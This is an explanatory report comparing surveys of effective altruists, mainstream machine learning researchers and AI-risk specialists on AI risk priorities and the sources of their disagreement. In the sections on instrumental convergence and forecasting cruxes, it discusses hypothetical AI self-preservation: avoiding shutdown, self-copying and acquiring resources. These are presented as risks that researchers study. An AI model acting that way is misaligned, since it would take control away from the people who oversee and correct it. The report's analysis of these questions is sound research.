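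Four ideas tend to go together: longtermism, a willingness to support projects that will probably fail but could do enormous good, indifference to risk, and the belief that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Jamie E and Moss averaged each person's agreement with all four and found that this average had a correlation of 0.55 with how far the person favoured longtermist over neartermist causes, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation in that preference.

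The connection makes sense because a small chance of preventing extinction looks like a much better use of money to someone who counts all future generations and accepts long odds. But agreement with these ideas was only weakly related to how people rated biosecurity, which also aims to prevent global catastrophe. Effective altruists who rated AI risk highly also tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

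Readers of both surveys asked whether AI still belongs among longtermist causes, since anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has reason to worry about people alive today. AE Studio replied that its questions couldn't show whether respondents saw the risk as near or distant. In the 2024 EA Survey, people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did. However, the survey labelled this option "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who only feared an AI disaster in the 2030s would naturally choose it too.

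### What leaders and funders prefer

The movement's leaders want to spend more on longtermist causes than its members do. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who run core EA organisations and projects. It asked them to divide the movement's resources over the next five years between almost the same categories as EA Survey respondents did.

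| Resources for | All members | Highly engaged members | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| Near-term causes that help people | 36.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | 23.8% |

The averages for all members are slightly too high, because they add up to about 106% with the 10% for other causes. Even so, highly engaged members are clearly closer to the leaders than members as a whole. The groups differ mainly on how much to spend on helping people now, while all three give animals about a quarter. Individual leaders' answers for longtermist causes ranged from about 25% to 80%.

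Leaders and members differed little on AI in 2024. Leaders gave it 26.8%, and the 600 members surveyed gave it 23.2%. Leaders also had to set aside money for community building, which wasn't a separate option for members. Without that item, the leaders' share for AI would be about 30%.

A year earlier, however, a different set of leaders at the 2023 forum thought that 47% of the movement's work should go towards reducing existential risk from AI, about twice the members' figure. The question and its categories were different that year, and the 2024 guests were weighted towards people who dealt with the movement's public image and funding. Rethink Priorities also found much less agreement in 2024 that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas, and warned that this could reflect the choice of guests. The difference between leaders and members may therefore be slight or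 very large, depending on which leaders are surveyed.

Leaders' views also depend partly on funders' views. Attendees at the 2023 forum rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities, and the average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally).

Open Philanthropy's spending was less focused on AI than its reputation suggests. In 2024, roughly 18% of its grant money went to AI risk and 47% to global health, so it spent a smaller share on AI than effective altruists said they wanted. AE Studio suggested that effective altruists misjudged their community's enthusiasm for AI because they took their cue from big funders. If so, they were probably responding more to what the funders said about AI than to how they spent their money.

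Funding has since moved towards AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $400 million of its roughly $1 billion total to AI safety that year, and expects $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. The 2025 estimate comes from public grants, including some for other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for helping people and farm animals, so the two areas received about equal amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder that Jaan Tallinn finances, directed 86% of its $34 million to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

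Totals for the whole movement are less reliable. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first showed a steady decline in EA grants since 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for missing funders. One reader also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

Smaller donors have different priorities from the big funders. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about 86,000 people gave through effective-giving organisations in 2025. It also estimates that roughly half of the money these organisations moved went to global health and 30% to global catastrophic risks. Less engaged respondents to the EA Survey proposed a very similar split.

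## What do mainstream machine learning researchers worry about most?

Mainstream machine learning researchers worry most about what people will do with AI, such as committing crimes, using it carelessly or spreading false information. When the UCL team asked for a single greatest worry in 2024, only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. People can take a risk seriously without ranking it first, so this is compatible with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable.

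### One worry each

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and got 3,718 answers. They sorted the answers by hand after finding that software that groups texts by topic didn't help. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for irrelevant answers, and put each answer into up to three.

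| Worry | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or others | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Jobs | Unemployment, replacement of workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
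| Bias | Unfair results | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | Control of AI by a few companies or people | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Nothing | No worries about AI | 1.4% |

Existential risk came 16th in the full list, with about 126 answers. The shares for all categories add up to roughly 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories, and some of those 126 people probably also mentioned another worry.

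The boundaries between categories are unclear. The team illustrates "misuse", as distinct from "malicious use", with an answer about a powerful tool falling into the wrong hands, which sounds malicious. Few respondents explained what kind of misuse they had in mind. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports doing most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. The team doesn't report how often two people sorting the same answers independently would have agreed.

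The choice of categories also affects how rare concern about existential risk looks. Four other categories cover related worries: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk they make up at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. But combining malicious use with misuse, overuse and uncritical use also produces a larger share, nearly 25% of answers. Not everyone in the four related categories feared a catastrophe, and one answer under "advanced AI" only called AGI the most interesting issue. The share of researchers whose main worry was losing control of powerful AI is therefore probably between 3% and 12%.

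Nearly as many answers concerned other people's mistaken beliefs about AI, with public understanding and hype together accounting for up to 10.5%. ESPAI respondents had a similar complaint in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, about 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### AGI believers and sceptics

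Among the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined, so people may have agreed with quite different claims.

Those who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to worry about existential risk, at 5% against 1% of those who didn't. For hype the pattern was reversed, at 2% against 10%. O’Donovan and colleagues attach the 5% and 1% to "existential risk/alignment", but the figures are too low for both categories combined. If 2% of the undecided group named existential risk, the overall share would be

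0.51 × 5% + 0.24 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 3.3%

which is almost exactly the share for existential risk alone.

Belief in AGI thus makes a large relative difference but a small absolute one, since around 95% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named something else. According to Karanam, researchers in industry were as likely as others to name this worry, but more likely to mention hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%).

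### Are researchers optimistic overall?

Mainstream machine learning researchers tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics surveyed the UK public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could do nothing positive for people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

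The 87% includes everyone who saw an even balance of benefits and risks, so it overstates how many researchers are optimists. Someone who expects both enormous benefits and enormous dangers could choose that answer. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 41% as seeing both high risks and high benefits, and only 21% as simply positive.

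Researchers and the public disagreed less about harms. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less contact between people among researchers. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the others.

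### How ESPAI ranked eleven dangers

In ESPAI 2023, 1,345 respondents rated each of eleven scenarios as deserving no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
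| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Between 30% and 71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Between 30% and 71% |

Grace and colleagues don't give exact percentages for the two scenarios about AI with the wrong goals, but both fall between 30%, which every scenario passed, and 71%, the fifth-highest total. Ranked by "extreme" concern alone, the catastrophe came seventh of the eleven scenarios, just below bias in decisions such as hiring, and the loss of human influence came tenth.

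Respondents may think a scenario deserves concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and their answers don't show which. But hardly anyone would call an AI-caused catastrophe less harmful than biased hiring, so respondents must have ranked it lower mostly because they doubt that it will happen, or that it will happen within thirty years.

Respondents also worried about less familiar harms. For example, 73% thought that dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, which could kill millions, deserved at least substantial concern. The top five scenarios differ from the two about wrong goals mainly in that they don't require an AI system to pursue aims of its own. In the UCL answers, malicious use also came first, with alignment well behind.

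The survey also described the problem of giving advanced AI the wrong goals, summarizing an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

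### How can 3% and 5% both be true?

The 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, and the 5% is the median estimate of its probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about fraud, the median estimate would be 5% and nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

In ESPAI, the respondents who ranked false information above an AI catastrophe belonged to the same sample whose members typically gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. Differences between the two samples therefore can't fully explain this pattern.

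The UCL survey also shows that researchers' top worries reveal little about their other worries. Only 3.8% of the answers to the open question mentioned inequality, yet in another part of the survey, a large majority of respondents said they worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. The 3.8% therefore doesn't show that researchers don't care about inequality, and the 3.4% for existential risk doesn't show that they don't care about that either.

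There is some tension between the figures all the same. The world has about eight billion people, so a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million lives

Misinformation would have to be extraordinarily destructive to cause as many expected deaths as a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher who believed the 5% estimate and ranked worries by expected deaths would name extinction, but almost none of the researchers did.

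Perhaps most people don't rank worries this way. The UCL team set no time frame, so people who have just seen a deepfake may mention that before a disaster that might be decades away. Many ESPAI respondents may also have been unsure of their 5%. Grace and colleagues asked for a number and named extinction in the question, while the UCL team left people to think of a danger themselves. Someone who had never considered extinction could still write "5%" when asked, but would be unlikely to bring it up unprompted. Some ESPAI respondents were also thinking of outcomes milder than extinction.

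Comparing ESPAI with the UCL survey gives a rough check on whether researchers who think extinction is more likely also name it as their main worry. On ESPAI's general question, which set no time limit, 47% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. In the UCL survey, existential risk and the four related categories together made up at most 12% of answers. If the two samples held similar views, most researchers who saw at least a 10% chance must have named another worry. But UCL's sample also includes social scientists and scientists from other fields, who may see less risk.

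The 3% is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers are concerned about extinction. Karanam asks in the title of an article whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the data. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the 51% of their respondents who thought AGI inevitable, unless many of them had a modest idea of AGI. But the UCL survey is good evidence about researchers' priorities, unlike the 5% median. The ESPAI headlines can give the false impression that the field is preoccupied with extinction.

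### The dispute between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI's forecasting questions, drawing on an idea from the sociology of science that people who work closely with a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If that is right, the researchers' uncertainty is one of the most useful things a survey can record. Karanam values answers to forecasting questions because they show how the people steering the technology currently see its risks, not because they predict anything.

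In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace defends asking researchers for guesses. She says people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax. Even very uncertain answers show that this assumption is false. Governments also can't avoid guessing, because deciding whether to regulate or rush a technology depends on some view of its benefits and harms. Grace doesn't think the forecasts are reliable, and says they should prompt closer study more than action on the exact numbers.

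The two teams agree that researchers are poor forecasters but disagree about whether their forecasts are still useful. Grace is right that these forecasts can disprove a claim that researchers in general are confident. The charge that ESPAI hides uncertainty is only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues publish the spread of answers and test several wordings. The charge applies better to the press coverage, which usually reduces the results to one number.

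Grace raised her own objections to the UCL survey in late 2025, before the UCL team published its full account in March 2026. She put its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. She also wrote that the team had chosen its survey population in a way outsiders couldn't check, had apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and didn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure bias in who responded.

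The response rate depends on whom one counts:

| Stage | UCL (99,516 invited) | ESPAI 2023 (20,066 emailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Counted as respondents | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

The UCL team reports the 7.6% figure and Grace reports the 4% figure, while ESPAI's 15% response rate counts anyone who answered at least one question and excludes email addresses that didn't work. Each side has chosen the measure that favors it. The fairest comparison is probably of completion rates, and ESPAI's was about two and a half times UCL's. The $50 payment presumably explains much of the difference.

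The 2026 paper largely resolves the complaint about the population. The UCL team invited a random selection of authors whose papers were submitted to four AI-related sections of arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The team reports keeping only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, so missing consent seems to account for the 1,058 exclusions (19.9% of completed surveys). There is no obvious reason why people who missed the box would have unusual opinions about AI.

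The complaint about bias still stands. O’Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders and accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply, but they don't compare respondents with non-respondents as ESPAI did. It is unlikely to matter much for the 3%, though. Suppose researchers whose main worry was existential risk were only half as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share would be

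(2 × 0.034) / (2 × 0.034 + 0.966) ≈ 0.066

or less than 7%. A bias that strong would double the figure, but existential risk would still be the main worry of a small minority.

### What specialists in AI risk say

The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned in late 2025 needed at least two years' experience working on AI risk or governance, or three substantial publications on the subject, so they are not a sample of mainstream ML researchers. Most came from universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers, and risk managers at banks and other large companies. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. The panel is closer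 to the safety field than to the people ESPAI and UCL surveyed, but it covers a wider range of AI risks than the safety field usually does.

The study used the Delphi method. The experts answered in September 2025, then saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their answers in October and again in November. This process can correct misunderstandings and bring up arguments that some experts had missed, and anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to dominate. But the final answers are no longer independent, so when experts converge, they may have learned from each other or simply drifted towards the majority. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds.

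For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, the highest averages went to AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks (all 3.49), followed by the concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44). These averages are nearly equal, but the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 differed more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. It was about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. All of these estimates use the study's broad definition of catastrophe and assume no new efforts to reduce the risks.

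One question is more comparable with UCL's because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. When asked which three concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the concentration of power, and 22.1% disinformation and influence campaigns. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have got 3/24, or 12.5%. AI with conflicting goals was not in the top five, even though 46% of the panel claimed expertise in it. Some experts who worried about it may have chosen "dangerous capabilities" instead. That category, chosen by 21.6%, covers harm from misaligned systems as well as from malicious people.

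Deliberate harm by people is thus the top concern among these specialists, as it is among the researchers UCL surveyed. The concentration of power ranks much higher than it did in the UCL survey, although any particular risk is more likely to be picked when respondents can choose three. Even specialists don't always worry most about the risks they consider most severe. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's top concerns but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured something the experts cared about, or that risks outside their own expertise seemed more striking to them.

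## Why do safety researchers and other AI researchers disagree?

Much of the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers probably comes from self-selection, because people who find the arguments about catastrophic risk convincing are the ones who go into safety work. The rest seems to come from different assumptions about what advanced AI will be like and how much weight a long theoretical argument deserves. Two other explanations, one from each group, explain little of the gap. Safety researchers sometimes argue that other AI researchers haven't encountered the arguments about catastrophic risk, while just over half of mainstream researchers think that people worry about future AI largely because they misunderstand AI research.

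### Nine statements about AI risk

Field gave 111 AI experts nine statements based on common objections to AI safety. Field used a language model to extract objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard case for existential risk, then turned the nine leading ones into statements. In this survey, AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

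The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are shortened. A "moral patient" is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
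| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
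| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Just as only seven of the ten safety researchers seem to have answered these statements, the averages for the other groups fit answers from 55 of the 73 academics and 14 of the 18 people from industry. With groups of seven and 55, and a typical standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference between safety researchers and academics is about

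1.2 × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.48

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one point. Five of the nine gaps are at least that large, and the biggest are on whether people overstate the risks (1.70) and whether people can always turn AI off (1.64). A bigger worry than chance is that the seven people, mostly from one fellowship, may differ a good deal from the safety field as a whole.

Academics were almost as likely as safety researchers to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and the two groups differed by only half a point on whether future AIs will be tools without goals. They disagreed much more about whether such systems can be controlled and how soon anyone needs to worry. Safety researchers were also far more likely to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, which most of the AAAI's respondents doubted.

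### The "tool" and "agent" pictures

Field divides the experts' beliefs into two broad pictures, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

On the tool picture, a more capable AI is still software that does what somebody uses it for. One respondent argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate properties, so a language model can know a great deal without having any aims. If that is right, the dangers come from careless users, criminals and companies, and an AI that misbehaves has a fault for engineers to fix.

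The agent picture relies on an argument called *instrumental convergence*. Suppose an AI can plan and has a goal, however harmless. It can't achieve the goal if somebody switches it off, and it can usually achieve more with extra money, computing power or access. A capable planner would therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, even if nobody had designed it to want to survive. On this view, an off switch is reliable only if the system has no reason to interfere with it, or no way to.

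Field found that people who agreed with one "tool" statement tended to agree with the others, and the same was true of the "agent" statements. But the published correlations are modest. For example, agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with agreement that the risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. Correlations also can't show that people fall into two camps, because they can arise when views vary continuously, as height and weight do. Many of Field's respondents may hold a mixture of the two pictures, since 51% expected self-preservation drives and 43% thought the risks were overstated.

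### Have other researchers met the arguments?

People can attribute the disagreement to unfamiliarity without thinking that AI researchers are ignorant or careless. Someone who has spent ten years on computer vision may have had no reason to read about controlling systems that don't exist yet. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI researchers to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity. If the arguments are good and most researchers haven't read them, one would expect a large gap in opinion.

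Field tested how well respondents knew four terms from the safety literature:

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
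| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract reports that 21% of respondents had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% must have known a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

People who knew these terms were somewhat less likely to hold "tool" beliefs. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 85 people seem to have answered the statements, so the 15% is probably three people out of 20. Field's figures also include the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed with the statement, because their average was 1.29. If all seven knew the term, then 3 of the other 13 people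 who knew it agreed, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but the group is very small.

The other correlations between familiarity and belief are also weak. The strongest, −0.30, is between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people can always turn AI off. Field's chart marks it as significant at the 0.001 level, but a correlation of that size would not quite reach that level with 111 people. Field may have counted each person's answers from before and after the reading task separately, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Familiarity with the terms was almost uncorrelated with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

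Knowing the jargon is only a rough measure of having encountered an argument. More than 40% of the sample were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", the standard theory of how a program learns by reducing its errors on examples, although many of them must use the idea every day. Similarly, 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

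A sceptic could also use familiarity to argue the opposite. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about (r = 0.28, p = 0.011). Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say so, but this link was weaker and could easily be chance (r = −0.14, p = 0.22). One could argue from this evidence as easily that worried people don't know enough machine learning as that unworried people don't know enough about safety, but neither conclusion would be reliable.

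ESPAI has a much larger sample, and it suggests that thinking about the subject has a small effect. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely extinction or similar disempowerment was, the median answer was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little. (An appendix table shows a far bigger difference, but it can't be right. It has 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while another table gives the same group a median of 5% for that outcome.) Even the small difference may not be an effect of thinking about the subject, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

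### Does reading or hearing the arguments change minds?

An experiment can get around this problem by giving the arguments to people who didn't seek them out. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and then repeated the nine statements. Three of the texts were warnings:

- an excerpt on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook;
- an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about other technologies;
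- a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner.

The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a comparison.

Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. After the reading, concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. This is weak evidence that arguments don't work. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a point on the five-point scale. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of whether a book or a year of study would persuade somebody.

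The written comments are more revealing. One respondent complained that a text offered drama instead of evidence. Another objected to extending a trend line into the future, because trends level off. A third objected similarly to assuming that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a human. All three had understood what they read but rejected the reasoning.

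People who heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026 changed their estimates more. Kestin and Soares report that the average estimate of the risk rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the arguments before the event, by 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 among the ten self-described experts. So an hour of talk and discussion can change newcomers' estimates, at least in the short term. Kestin raised counterarguments during the event, but some people may still have felt pressure to agree with Soares.

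Before the talk, however, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who hardly knew them. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low estimates, the newcomers should have given lower estimates. Perhaps they would have in a more ordinary audience, since newcomers who attend a talk about human extinction are probably unusually worried already.

Many mainstream researchers believe that the other side misunderstands AI research. In ESPAI 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents to a question on the topic attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to such misunderstandings, compared with 59% in 2022. Only 17% of the 2023 respondents answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

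Respondents weren't told whose concerns the question meant, and Grace and colleagues suggest that they were thinking of the general public's. A researcher could easily believe that most public fears come from films and still respect the arguments of a colleague who works on alignment. The 55% therefore doesn't show what mainstream researchers think of the safety field. It also can't mean that they see no real danger, given the probabilities of extinction they gave in the same survey.

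### Eight weeks of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament on existential risk did little to change either side's views. The two sides may therefore not disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments. However, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the subject and had too many other questions to discuss.

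The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

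| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

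The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups' estimates still ended up more than a hundredfold apart, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement, at least among these people, was not due to unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments.

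Scholars outside AI can also be slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in joint research with people they disagreed with, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would have an answer by 2030. A simple rule limits how much anyone can expect to learn from one. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If the sign would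 raise the estimate to 3.37%, its absence has to lower it to 0.41%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, because they gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. Yet learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

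The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Much-discussed topics such as the economic effects of AI mattered little to either group, but whether their own peers would change their minds mattered to both. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers whose reasoning they trust to respond to new information, though a wish to fit in could have the same effect. Either way, the influence of peers helps explain how the two communities can read the same news for years and still disagree.

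This is good evidence about why some thoughtful people disagree, but it only partly answers the question about AI researchers. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the members of the concerned group. The institute also chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, which left out people with moderate views, who might have changed their minds more easily.

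### Do worried people choose safety work?

Selection can produce disagreement without anyone making a mistake. Two students may hear the same argument, and only the one who finds it convincing applies for a job in AI safety. Ten years later, that student knows far more about the subject than the other and is far more worried, but was already worried before gaining that knowledge. The earlier calculation from ESPAI's figures shows that this kind of sorting could produce nearly all of the difference in risk estimates between the Summit's attendees and mainstream researchers.

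Conversely, Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose a career in AI may be inclined towards low estimates of its dangers. Somebody who thought that advanced AI would probably kill everyone might well prefer not to help build it. Surveys of mainstream researchers would then miss some of the most worried people who could have joined the field. People who solve technical problems for a living may also be quick to assume that alignment is another problem they can solve.

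The safety researchers Field surveyed had chosen to work on safety, and most had then won places on a fellowship for people interested in it, so it is unsurprising that they were more worried than the academics. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

No survey discussed so far can measure how much of the gap comes from selection, because none followed people from before they chose a career. A study that compared students who took an AI safety course with applicants whom the organisers turned away at random would be much more informative. The Harvard results suggest that learning about the arguments has some effect of its own, and the difference between 9% and 5% in ESPAI is consistent with this. But both are small compared with the difference between the Summit's 25% and ESPAI's 5%.

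Being worried before they entered the field doesn't make safety researchers wrong, since a person can enter a field because of a fear and then find good reasons for it. Selection also doesn't explain why the original argument convinced one student and not the other.

### AI as a "normal technology"

The strongest version of the view that AI is a tool comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that after a powerful method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions then have to learn to use them. This takes decades where mistakes have serious consequences, so they expect society to have time to notice problems and adapt. They reject the comparison of AI to a new species,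 and think people can keep control of it with a range of fairly ordinary measures, without first having to solve alignment.

This argument is much better than "we can just turn it off". It doesn't depend on AI staying weak, and it gives a reason why impressive laboratory results might not bring sudden upheaval. Its main weakness is that it relies on the slow pace of earlier technologies, which is a poor guide if AI can do most of the work of putting itself to use, or if one badly controlled system can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

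Participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed in much the same way. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most mental work by 2100, but their estimates of when it would replace humans as the main force in the world differed by about four centuries. The sceptics expected some tasks to require people for a long time, and thought that killing every human might remain difficult even for a very capable AI.

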